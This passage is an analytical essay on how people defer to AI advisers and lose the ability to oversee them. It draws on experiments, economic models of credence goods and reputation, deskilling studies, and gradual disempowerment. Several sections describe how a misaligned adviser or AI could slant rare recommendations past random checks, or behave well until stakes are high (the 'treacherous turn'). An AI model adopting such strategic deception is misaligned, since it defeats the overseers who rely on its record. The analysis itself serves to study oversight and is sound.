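Their second experiment varied how hard it was to check the chatbot's answers by giving some people only 30 seconds per question. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% of the time without it. This gives little support to the prediction that people check less when checking is harder. But the limit also left less time to consult the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of harder checking.

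Even with pay and feedback, people followed wrong advice 58% of the time, and Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender persists. This looks more reasonable and less like bias given the participants' average accuracy, which the table shows as the share of questions they answered correctly. For the first experiment, the figure with the chatbot is the average of their accuracy when the chatbot was right (71.0%) and when it was wrong (31.5%).

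| Group | Without the chatbot | With access to it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

In four of the five groups, people did better on average with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time than alone. The fifth group, which had pay and feedback, did about equally well either way. (In the second and third experiments, accuracy without the chatbot was based on one question per person.) Relying on the chatbot therefore did not make people less accurate overall, and it probably saved them some effort.

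Checking the chatbot's answers was also not necessarily worth the effort, even with pay. Suppose a participant knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, and that another 30 seconds of thought would let her correct half of its errors. Ignoring the lottery, each check would earn her five cents on average, or $6 an hour, and she might reasonably decide not to bother. Nobody had told participants that the chatbot had hidden instructions to mislead them, so most probably thought it was more reliable than it was, and checking would have seemed even less worthwhile.

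Shaw and Nave also count every time someone adopts a wrong answer from the chatbot as surrender. Some of these people may have thought about the puzzle, made the usual mistake on their own, and then seen that the chatbot gave the same answer. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got more than half the answers wrong.

As in the programming experiment, the clearest sign of bias is people's confidence. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, about twice as much as it raised accuracy. People who had received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident. They got no feedback on their answers, so perhaps they could not have known how often it was wrong. But people who worked alone were also overconfident, and the chatbot widened the gap between confidence and accuracy.

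### How much each explanation covers

None of these studies compares how much people check with how much they ideally should, as Moray wanted, so nobody can yet say what percentage of deference is bias. With pay and feedback, people followed wrong advice in 58% of cases instead of 80%, which shows that some deference responds to reasons. The remaining 58% wasn't necessarily bias, because some of those people would have made the same mistake without the chatbot and others had little to gain from checking. Feedback may also have corrected some bias, which would account for part of the 22-point drop.

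Good reasons probably explain most of the variation in what people choose to check. Developers check production code more carefully than prototypes, and users reject plans far more often than single commands. Bias better explains why people remain so sure of their work after a check that could not have found the error. Unnoticed lapses in checking are harder to attribute to either cause, because people may start by responding sensibly to the AI's good record and then continue out of habit after the task or the stakes have changed.

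The claim that a principal can lose control without making a mistake describes some real users better than others. It fits the developer who lets an agent run freely on a prototype because errors there hardly matter, but not a programmer who reruns the supplied example, knows that it covers only the basics, and still feels certain that the code is right. Both may approve the same output, so no one could tell from a record of their approvals which of them had made a mistake.

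## Why might a principal never discover that her trust is misplaced?

A record of approvals can't show whether the official was right to trust her adviser, but the results of its advice might. Suppose she thinks there is a probability m that the adviser is misaligned, meaning that it sometimes slants a recommendation towards aims she doesn't share. When she sees a result r, Bayes' rule changes that probability to

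m′ = mP(r | misaligned) / [mP(r | misaligned) + (1 − m)P(r | aligned)].

The principal learns something about her adviser only if the result is more likely with one kind of adviser than with the other. Otherwise, m does not change.

### Advice that nobody can judge afterwards

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the idea of a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast such goods with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which she can judge after drinking it.

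Car repairs are a typical credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that a driver can see whether her car runs again after a repair. If it does, she can't tell whether it needed the new engine she paid for or only an adjustment. She will therefore notice if the mechanic did too little, but not if he did too much.

The official is in the same position with the favoured firm's contracts, because an overpriced bridge can be as sound as a fairly priced one. Suppose she starts with m at 10%, and bridges are equally likely to stand whether the adviser is aligned or misaligned. After a thousand sound bridges, m is still 10%. She has good evidence that the firm can build bridges, but still doesn't know why the adviser keeps choosing it. She learns even less from the projects she turned down on the adviser's recommendation, because they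 have no results.

A partial check may only change how the seller cheats. If a driver can't see what her mechanic did, the mechanic's most profitable fraud is to make the small repair and charge for the big one. If she asks to see the old engine, he cheats instead by replacing an engine that only needed adjusting. Likewise, an auditor who confirms that all the steel on the invoice is in the bridge has ruled out false billing, but still doesn't know whether the bridge needed that much steel.

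Outsiders can sometimes detect the problem by comparing groups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Overtreatment may not explain the whole difference, since doctors may be healthier than other people or too wary of surgery. But no patient could have discovered the difference from her own recovery. The official could compare her bridges with those of a district that takes its advice elsewhere, if such a district still exists.

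Buyers of credence goods are not always cheated. In the model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, sellers choose prices that leave them no reason to cheat if three conditions hold: all customers are alike, a second diagnosis is too expensive to be worth getting, and customers either can verify the treatment or have a legal claim if it was inadequate. Customers can then trust the seller because of his incentives, even though they never learn whether he was honest. The official would need a similar reason to trust her adviser, and its record on bridges is not such a reason.

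### When the best policy is to stop learning

Even if every result were visible, a patient and perfectly rational person might never learn which of two options is better. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a shop that can charge either of two prices but doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. This is like choosing between two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that pay out at unknown rates. The shop can offer each customer only one price, so to learn about one it must give up whatever it would have earned from the other. Rothschild showed that a shop following the best possible policy has a nonzero probability of settling on the less profitable price for ever.

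Suppose, to simplify, that the shop knows it earns an average of 50p per customer at its old price. At a new price it would earn £1 from each customer who buys, and it thinks it equally likely that three-quarters of customers would buy or only a quarter. It values profit from the next customer at 90% of profit from this one.

Each sale at the new price triples the odds that it is the better price, and each refusal divides them by three. The best policy is to keep trying the new price until refusals outnumber sales by two. By then, there is only a 10% chance that the new price is better. The next trial would earn 30p on average instead of 50p, and what the shop might learn isn't worth losing 20p. The shop goes back to the old price and gets no more evidence about the new one.

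If the new price is better, there is still a one in nine chance that refusals will get two ahead at some point and the shop will abandon it. A more patient shop, which values the next customer's profit at 99% of this one's, would wait until refusals were four ahead. Its risk of abandoning the better price would fall to one in 81, but no shop that discounts future profit at all can reduce this risk to zero.

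The official could make the same kind of error when she chooses between her adviser and her own engineers. She knows how well projects go when she follows the adviser, and tries the engineers on a few to see if they do better. If the first two fail, she may reasonably go back to the adviser for good, even though the engineers were better and had bad luck. This can happen even if the adviser has slanted nothing. She could avoid the problem if she could see how the engineers' plans would have turned out while she followed the adviser's, but a town usually builds only one of the plans for a bridge.

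### What twenty clean checks prove

The official does check 20 recommendations a week. Suppose she picks them at random, and that a full check always reveals whether the adviser slanted the recommendation. If a misaligned adviser slants a share s of its recommendations, it will pass n checks with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. An aligned adviser always passes. After n clean checks, the probability that the adviser is misaligned is therefore

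m′ = m(1 − s)ⁿ / [m(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − m].

The table shows the result if she starts with m at 10%.

| A misaligned adviser slants | After 20 clean checks | After 200 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| one in ten | 1.3% | practically 0% |
| one in a hundred | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| one in a thousand | 9.8% | 8.3% |

If a principal checks 20 recommendations and finds none slanted, she has good evidence that her adviser doesn't slant them often, but very weak evidence that it doesn't slant one in a hundred. An adviser that did would pass all 20 checks about 82% of the time, and at 200 recommendations a week it would slant about a hundred a year. She would need about 210 clean checks, or more than ten weeks' work at 20 a week, to have as much evidence against this adviser as 20 clean checks give her against one that slants one recommendation in ten.

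Checks that miss some slanted recommendations make slants seem rarer than they are. If an adviser slants one recommendation in ten and the checks catch one slant in five, the principal finds a slant in about one recommendation in fifty, just as she would if the adviser slanted one in fifty and the checks caught them all.

She may also be unable to tell a slanted recommendation from an honest mistake. Suppose an aligned adviser makes bad recommendations 5% of the time and a misaligned one 6% of the time, because it adds a few slanted ones to the usual mistakes. She would need about 2,250 checks on average, or more than two years' work at 20 a week, to become as confident as she was after the 20 clean checks in the first row of the table.

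She could always make more checks, but Rothschild's reasoning applies to these too. Suppose that exposing a misaligned adviser would save her 700 hours' worth of harm, and that it slants one recommendation in ten. If she checks only to find out about the adviser, the next one-hour check is worth making as long as

m × 1/10 × 700 > 1,

or m is above about 1.4%. She begins at 10%, so she starts checking. After 20 clean checks m is 1.3%, and she is right to stop. A misaligned adviser will survive that many checks about 12% of the time, and she will have no reason to look again.

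Now suppose that the misaligned adviser slants only one recommendation in a hundred, but that each slanted one does ten times as much harm. Exposing the adviser would still save 700 hours, but the first check would be worth only 0.1 × 0.01 × 700 = 0.7 hours, so she would never make it. Rare, serious slants would get less checking than frequent, minor ones, even though they do the same total harm. This changes if she can tell beforehand which files could do serious harm, since she can then concentrate her checks on those. She could also commit to a fixed number of random checks, even if some don't look worthwhile at the time.

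### An adviser that earns trust on purpose

So far we have assumed that a misaligned adviser slants its recommendations at a fixed rate, but a strategic adviser could choose when to be honest. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a principal who must decide whether to trust an adviser without being sure of his motives. He may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, whose interests oppose hers. She can judge him only by what he does, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and useful information.

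In a simplified version with two years, each year is either wet or dry with equal probability, and only the adviser knows which. The official divides a fund between flood defences and reservoirs. If she puts a share a of it into the right one, her loss is x(1 − a)², where the stake x is how much the decision matters that year. An adviser who is a friend always tells her the truth, and an enemy wants her loss to be as large as possible. At the end of each year she sees whether the adviser told the truth.

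Let m now be the probability that the adviser is an enemy, and q the probability that an enemy tells the truth this year. If the report turns out to be true, she updates to

m′ = mq / (mq + 1 − m).

If the adviser's report turns out to be false, the principal knows that he is an enemy. But if an enemy is certain to tell the truth this year (q = 1), she learns nothing about his motives from a true report, and her trust in him stays the same (m′ = m).

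An enemy lies in the second year because he won't need the official's trust afterwards. She knows an enemy would lie then, but she still thinks the adviser is 90% likely to be a friend, so her best choice is to put 90% of the fund where he tells her. If he is an enemy, she loses 0.81 of that year's stake. If she had already exposed him, she would have ignored him and divided the fund equally, losing only 0.25. Keeping his reputation until the second year is therefore worth 0.56 of that year's stake to an enemy.

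An enemy adviser could make the principal lose the entire first-year stake by lying that year, because she expects even an enemy to be honest then and follows his report completely. But he does better to tell the truth if the second year's stake is at least 1.8 times the first, so he is honest while the stakes are low.

Trusting him is still her best policy. Suppose the stakes are 100 hours in the first year and 200 in the second. If she ignores the adviser in both years, she loses 75 hours. If she trusts him as described, she loses nothing in the first year and 18 hours on average in the second. If he is an enemy, a one-in-ten chance that she knew about from the start, she loses 162 hours and would have done better to ignore him.

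### What she gains in the meantime

In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) analyse a longer game in which the employer benefits from a disloyal employee. A board fills a post for five terms. It can appoint a dull but safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 a term, or a more capable one, who is worth 1 in a term when he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 when he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is only a one in three chance that the capable candidate shares its aims, so it would choose the safe one if the post lasted a single term.

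If the capable candidate's aims differ from the board's, he gets 3 from following his own policy in the post, 2 from following the board's policy in the post, and 1 from being out of it, so he would rather follow the board's policy than lose the post. In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg describe, the board appoints him for the first four terms, and he follows its policy in the first three whatever his aims are. In the fourth term, a candidate with other aims follows the board's policy with probability one half. In the fifth, he follows his own policy if he is still in the post.

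The board's confidence that the candidate is loyal stays at one in three for the first three terms. If he behaves well in the fourth, it rises to one in two, just before the term when a disloyal candidate is sure to misbehave. Even so, the board can expect about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. If it had known he was disloyal, it would never have appointed him, and would have missed the good terms along with the bad. The board gains from not knowing, because a disloyal candidate behaves well only while he has a reputation to protect.

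According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in the typical equilibrium of models of this kind, the adviser builds trust and then exploits it, which destroys the trust. But real people may trust too much even by the standards of these models. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), people acted on messages from a sender who was either always truthful or trying to mislead them. One period mattered far more than the others, and about a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until that period and then lied. This earned them more than the other strategies they used.

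Most receivers in the experiment were not cautious in the important period if the sender had not lied before, contrary to the theory's prediction for fully rational players. Ettinger and Jehiel could explain the results by assuming that three-quarters of the players reasoned coarsely, without fully working out how a sender's behaviour would change with the stakes. So some of the misplaced trust in the experiment was a mistake in reasoning, unlike the official's trust.

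Watching an adviser for signs of bias can also make an honest one less useful. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), a good adviser has the same aims as the person she advises, but knows that he suspects her of favouring one side. If she gives the advice a biased adviser would give, he will trust her less next time, even if it turns out to be right. So she may lie now to keep her influence for later. If she cares enough about later decisions, he learns nothing from her.

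The official's adviser might likewise avoid recommending the suspect firm even when it is the best choice. Morris also identifies two benefits of judging advisers by what they recommend. Biased advisers restrain themselves, and the decision maker learns which kind of adviser she has. Any of these three effects can be the largest, so in some cases the official would do better if she could commit to ignoring what a recommendation suggests about the adviser's motives.

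### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar danger from advanced AI, which he called a "treacherous turn", in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, an AI system whose aims conflict with people's cooperates while it is weak, because they could still shut it down or change it. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it pursues its own aims without warning. As with Sobel's enemy, early good behaviour is no evidence of good aims, because a system with bad aims would behave just as well.

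For the comparison to hold, the AI system must have aims that extend beyond its current task, so that it will give up something now to get more later. It must also understand that people will judge how far to trust it by what it does now, and be able to recognise when a decision is important enough to be worth losing that trust.

The system's aims must also last, because it has less reason to wait if the developer might retrain or replace it before the important decision arrives. In the two-year example, suppose an enemy has an even chance of being replaced before the second year. He will then tell the truth in the first year only if the second year's stake is at least 3.6 times the first year's, instead of 1.8 times. An enemy who may soon be replaced is easier to discover, because he lies while less is at stake.

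Sobel's official also has no evidence about the adviser except the adviser's behaviour. People may have more evidence about an AI system, since they can run copies of it on the same case many times or study its internal workings. If these methods reliably revealed its aims, it could not build a false reputation by behaving well. But they would add little to the evidence from its record if they revealed only how it behaves in cases that it recognises as tests.

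The other obstacles don't depend on any of these assumptions. The fixed priorities that Park found in business software could lead to overpriced contracts or rare slanted recommendations even if the software has no plan to deceive. A system can also do well on the cases people have checked and badly on later ones simply because the later cases are different.

Sobel's enemy and Bostrom's AI system also turn at different times. The enemy turns when a decision matters more to him than his future influence. He can use his reputation only once, because the official stops listening to him after his first lie. Bostrom's AI system turns when people can no longer stop it, so they learn the truth too late to act on it.

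## How do sound choices add up to a position that cannot be reversed?

The official's speed and accuracy in checking files depend partly on how much she checked in earlier years. Suppose that after she has signed most files unread for a few years, a check takes her two hours instead of one and finds 40% of errors instead of 80%. With the 95% adviser, her threshold for checking a file rises from 25 hours of harm to 100. She is right to skip the files between those two thresholds, but skipping them gives her less practice, so the threshold may rise again.

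To get back to where she was, she would have to make many checks that aren't worth making for their own sake.

### Two places to end up

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this feedback between skill and reliance. They consider someone who does many similar tasks and gives a share x of them to an AI system. Her skill is θ and the AI's is θ_a, both between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The expected loss on a task is (1 − θ)² if she does it and (1 − θ_a)² if the AI does. Over time, her skill and her reliance change at these rates:

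dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − x)(1 − θ) − Δxθ]

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²].

In the first equation, she learns from the tasks she does herself and forgets because of the ones she delegates, and Δ is how strongly she forgets. In the second, she delegates more when the AI does better than she does and less when it does worse, and κ is how quickly she adjusts. The factors θ(1 − θ) and x(1 − x) keep θ and x between 0 and 1.

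She ends up in one of two stable positions. Either she does everything herself and her skill approaches 1, or she delegates everything and her skill approaches 0. Which one she reaches depends on where she starts. For each level of skill there is a share of delegation above which she slides towards full reliance, and this limit is higher for more skilled people. If she is exactly as skilled as the AI, the limit is

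x = (1 − θ_a)/(1 − θ_a + Δθ_a).

With θ_a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this threshold is one third. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who begins by delegating a quarter of her work will eventually do all of it herself, but if she begins by delegating 40%, she will eventually delegate all of it.

A better AI lowers the share of work a person can delegate without losing her skill. If θ_a rises to 0.8, even a person with a skill of 0.8 can safely delegate only a ninth of her work, and someone with a skill of 0.5 can delegate no more than that. A person who safely delegated a quarter of her work to the weaker AI will now lose her skill, even with the same starting ability and habits.

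The two outcomes arise because the share of tasks she delegates depends on results. If she delegated a quarter of her tasks regardless of results, her skill would settle at 0.6 from any starting point above zero.

Huang and Vishnoi also prove that help from a more skilled AI can improve her work at first but later leave it worse than if she had worked without the AI. Suppose her skill is 0.4, the AI's is 0.5, and she delegates 30% of her tasks. Her average loss immediately falls from 0.36 to about 0.33. But she is above the limit, so she ends up delegating everything, with a loss of 0.25 on every task. Without the AI, she would have kept practising, become more skilled than it, and brought her loss towards zero. A more capable AI can also lengthen the period when she seems to benefit.

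This result relies on the model's optimistic assumption that anyone who works alone long enough becomes perfect, and so always overtakes the AI in the end. Where the AI is better than any person could become, delegating everything may be the best way to get the work done, but a person who does so loses the ability to judge that work. The model doesn't include checking the AI's work, which Huang and Vishnoi list as future work. They intend the model to describe general patterns and have not fitted it to real people.

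The pattern holds under several changes to the assumptions. For example, if she studies what the AI produces, she keeps some skill even when she delegates everything, but there are still two possible outcomes. If she overestimates the AI, she is more likely to end up relying on it completely.

### Would a far-sighted person avoid the trap?

The person in this model considers only how well she and the AI perform now, not how delegating will affect her skill, so she can lose that skill by accident.

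Huang and Vishnoi consider what happens if she adds a penalty each time she delegates, to reflect the future value of her skill. If the penalty is 0.11, the AI's loss of 0.25 counts as 0.36, and she treats the AI as if its skill were only 0.4. The limit for someone with a skill of 0.4 is then 43%. The person who delegated 30% is now below that limit, so she keeps her skill. They do not work out how large the penalty would be for someone who weighed the future correctly, and for some people it would be too small to matter.

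Suppose the official could keep her skill by spending 100 hours a year on checks that are not otherwise worthwhile. If the adviser failed, her skill would save the town 2,000 hours of disruption. The checks are worth doing if the chance of failure is more than 5% a year. If she thinks it is 2%, she should let her skill lapse, however far ahead she looks. In fifty towns with equally sensible officials, about one a year would lose its adviser and have nobody able to take over.

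So a short-sighted principal can fall into the trap without seeing it, and a far-sighted one may knowingly accept the risk because avoiding it takes too much effort. She may also misjudge the risk, because twenty clean checks are weak evidence about rare failures. A low estimate of how often those failures happen then makes practice look wasteful.

It also matters whose future she considers. If her skill would take five years to fade and she leaves office in four, she can stop practising without any loss to herself, but her successor inherits an adviser nobody can check. The town might want her to keep practising, but she has no reason to unless someone makes it part of her job.

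### What doctors lost, and whether it came back

The best-known evidence that skill fades with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths at the end of 2021. The centres then used the system for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

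The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had learned the skill.

If the official's checks became less effective in the same proportion, they would find 63% of errors instead of 80%. She would then tolerate an expected loss of almost 1.6 hours on an unchecked file, up from 1.25.

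However, the study compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change significantly, and the average number of all adenomas fell by an amount that could be due to chance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that case mix, the season or an existing trend could still explain the result, and its search found no other direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after using AI.

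A Norwegian trial points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
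|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, and they may have been improving anyway. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' performance while they had it. If they largely ignored it, they kept practising their own skill and were unlikely to lose it.

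Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear after doctors stop using AI. A commentary on a third study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also finds the long-term results reassuring, though Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors in a three-year study may improve for other reasons.

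A temporary loss is much less serious for the official, because she could dismiss the adviser, work badly for a few months, and recover. A permanent loss, or a recovery that took years while the permits piled up, could keep her from dismissing it. The colonoscopy studies don't show which is more likely after ten years of reliance, because the Polish study covered only three months of exposure and the Norwegian doctors had mostly used AI for about a year or less.

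She may also lose the confidence to use the skill she has. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites studies in which doctors became less sure of their own diagnoses after relying on decision aids, and auditors who had worked mainly with such aids became less able to audit. An official who correctly sees that a contract is bad will still let it through if she no longer trusts her judgement enough to reject it.

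Buijsman and colleagues do not think every lost skill is a problem. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may be better off if she produces better code with AI. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions. An official can do without mental arithmetic as long as calculators work, but she needs her own judgement to tell whether the adviser is still giving good advice.

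### Paying for advice with authority

A principal can also give away authority gradually, in return for honest advice. In *Power Dynamics in Organizations* (2017), the economists Jin Li, Niko Matouschek and Michael Powell study a principal who rewards an adviser with a greater say in future decisions. A simplified example shows how her obligations to him can grow.

Every year the adviser has a favourite project, which is worth 1 to him. In half the years there is also a project that would suit the official much better but is worth nothing to the adviser, and only the adviser knows when there is one. He values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so getting his favourite every year for ever would be worth 10 to him.

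The official begins by promising the adviser benefits worth 5, which is what he would get on average if he always proposed her project when there was one. If he proposes her project this year, he gets nothing now, and the 5 she owes him grows to 5.6 because he has to wait a year. If he says there is none and gets his favourite, he receives 1 now, and the 4 she still owes him grows to 4.4. He does equally well either way, so he has no reason to lie. If he claims too often that there is no project for her, he uses up what she owes him, and she refuses his favourite.

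This works well until she has a run of good luck. After six of her projects in a row, she owes him 9.4. A seventh would bring the debt to 10.5, more than she could settle even by letting him decide everything for ever. She has to let him have his way for five years before the debt is low enough to allow another honest proposal. That proposal would bring the debt so close to 10 that he could then have his way for more than fifty years.

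A far-sighted official would probably stop before that last proposal. But the first six were worth accepting, and they still committed her to five years in which the adviser decides. If she broke her promise, he would stop mentioning the projects that suit her, and she has no other way to hear of them.

An AI adviser probably doesn't need to be rewarded for honesty, but the people around it may. For example, a vendor might agree to adapt its system to the town's files only in return for a ten-year contract. The official could be right to sign, even though the contract would make it harder for the town to leave in year three.

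### When careful review is good for everyone else

A firm that carefully reviews AI work releases its products later, while its competitors may benefit from the reviews. The firm trains reviewers who later work elsewhere, finds faults in AI systems that other firms also use, and reduces the chance of an accident that would harm the whole industry.

Suppose two firms each earn 5 if neither reviews carefully. Careful review by either firm costs that firm 3 and adds 2 to both firms' earnings. The table lists the first firm's earnings, then the second's.

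| | Second firm reviews carefully | Second firm reviews lightly |
|---|---|---|
| First firm reviews carefully | 6, 6 | 4, 7 |
| First firm reviews lightly | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Each firm earns 1 more by reviewing lightly, whatever the other does. Both therefore review lightly and earn 5 each, although each would earn 6 if both reviewed carefully. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both managers understand their situation fully.

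The firms could escape if each agreed to review carefully for as long as the other does. A firm that broke the agreement would gain 1 this year and lose 1 in every later year, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile if next year's earnings count for at least half as much as this year's. But the agreement requires each firm to see how carefully the other reviews, and an approval after an hour's reading looks the same as one after ten seconds.

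The firms also have to agree in time. Suppose both review lightly for several years, their best reviewers leave, and careful review now costs each firm 5 instead of 3. If both reviewed carefully, each would earn 5 − 5 + 4 = 4, which is less than the 5 it earns now. Each firm's careful review would still help the other as much as before, but an agreement to return to it would no longer benefit them, even if both were sure to keep it.

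### What happened to review at one company

One software company's experience illustrates part of this process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added.

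By April 2026, output per developer was slightly more than double its early 2025 level, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company made up the difference mainly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
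| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People kept reviewing pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved about twice as many without comment as before. Across the company, the number of pull requests with a human comment probably rose by about two-thirds, because there were so many more pull requests, but the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

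This may have been a sensible way to use people's time. Developers did not go on to reverse a larger share of pull requests, and they were not noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. AI-written pull requests were also no less likely than others to get a human review, once the researchers accounted for the author, the month and the size. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but note that these measures miss slower harm, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

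The company had not lost control, since it could have required human review for everything the next day. But to comment on even 39% of pull requests again, its reviewers would have had to comment on nearly twice as many as they did in April 2026. Otherwise, the company would have had to produce less, which would have been harder after a year of promising customers more features. Its main measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, showed the extra speed but not the change in who was reviewing.

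Data from other organisations shows a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of it. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that it reflects who uses AI more than how people treat AI code. Review is much rarer for the contributors whose work shows the most automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators. Their review rate fell below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects that were active throughout, but it was only about half even before AI tools arrived.

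### From one office to a whole society

Skill can disappear from a whole profession in a similar way. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) model this in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. When a person works something out for herself, she benefits and also adds a little to shared knowledge. An AI system that gives her good advice about her own case improves her decision today, but it also gives her less reason to make that effort, so she adds less to shared knowledge. If the advice is accurate enough and people's effort responds strongly to it, shared knowledge can eventually collapse, even though everyone still gets good personal advice.

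The official's reliance on the system also affects officials in nearby towns, who could ask her about bridges when she studied them herself. If they all take advice from the same system, none of them can ask a colleague who has studied bridges.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, extends the worry to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do these jobs better and more cheaply, competition will push firms and states to replace people, and those that don't will fall behind their rivals. People will then have less influence over the institutions they live under, even if no AI system seizes power or wants to.

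Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's ability to resist losing it in another. Workers who lose their wages have less money to spend on politics, and a government that no longer depends on their taxes has less reason to listen to them. The paper argues that humans could permanently lose their influence this way, which it counts as an existential catastrophe.

One reason for doubt is that people would still own companies and vote. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that these rights may come to mean less, much as the official's right to refuse means less when she can't judge what she is refusing. Still, formal rights sometimes hold up well. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many have treated those citizens badly, but Norway has remained a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends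 a good deal on the institutions in place before people lose their bargaining power.

Others may object that AI advisers would prevent the problem if everyone had one that shared their aims, because it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would help short-sighted people, but it would do less for the two firms, whose managers may already know what the table shows. The managers need a way to trust each other, and an adviser could provide one only if it could show each firm how the other was conducting its reviews.

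A government could also change the payoffs by fining each firm 2 for reviewing lightly, if it could observe how firms review. In the original table, careful review would then be each firm's better choice whatever the other did, and both would earn 6. This is probably the best reason to think that competition need not lead to disempowerment, because governments have imposed safety rules on many industries that would not have adopted them on their own.

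The same fine of 2 would fail once careful review cost each firm 5. A firm that reviewed lightly while the other was careful would earn 7 and keep 5 after the fine, compared with 4 if it reviewed carefully. The government would need a fine of more than 3. If that fine worked, both firms would be worse off than before, so they would have good reason to lobby against it. The government would also need inspectors who could still tell careful review from light.

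## Is it a loss if every choice was sound?

A defender of the official could say that nothing has gone wrong in her office. Nobody forced her to take an adviser, she can still ignore it, and she follows it only because she expects better results that way. She may simply be delegating efficiently, even if it looks as though the adviser has captured her office.

This defence rests on a simple proposition. Let A be the things a principal can do alone, and D the things she can do with an adviser. If she can still do everything in A, then

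max E[u] over A and D together ≥ max E[u] over A alone,

where E[u] is the result she expects by her own standards. The best choice on a longer list can't be worse than the best on a shorter one, so she can't expect to do worse because she has gained the option of taking advice.

Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, treat an AI system as a consultant with aims of its own, whose user can veto anything it proposes. In one of their examples, a person has to choose between two styles for an email and has no idea which is right. The right style gives her a payoff of 5 and the wrong one −10. Thinking carefully always gives her the answer but lowers her payoff by 4, so without help she thinks and ends up with 1. The consultant is right 90% of the time, and asking it lowers her payoff by 1. If she asks it and doesn't think, her expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 −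 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5. She now sends the wrong email one time in ten instead of never, but she is better off and wouldn't want to go back.

### What the proposition assumes

The proposition needs five assumptions, and each of them can fail in practice.

1. There is only one decision-maker. This fails when other people change what they do because she has an adviser.
2. She has correct beliefs about the adviser. This fails for users who stay confident after a check that could not have found the error.
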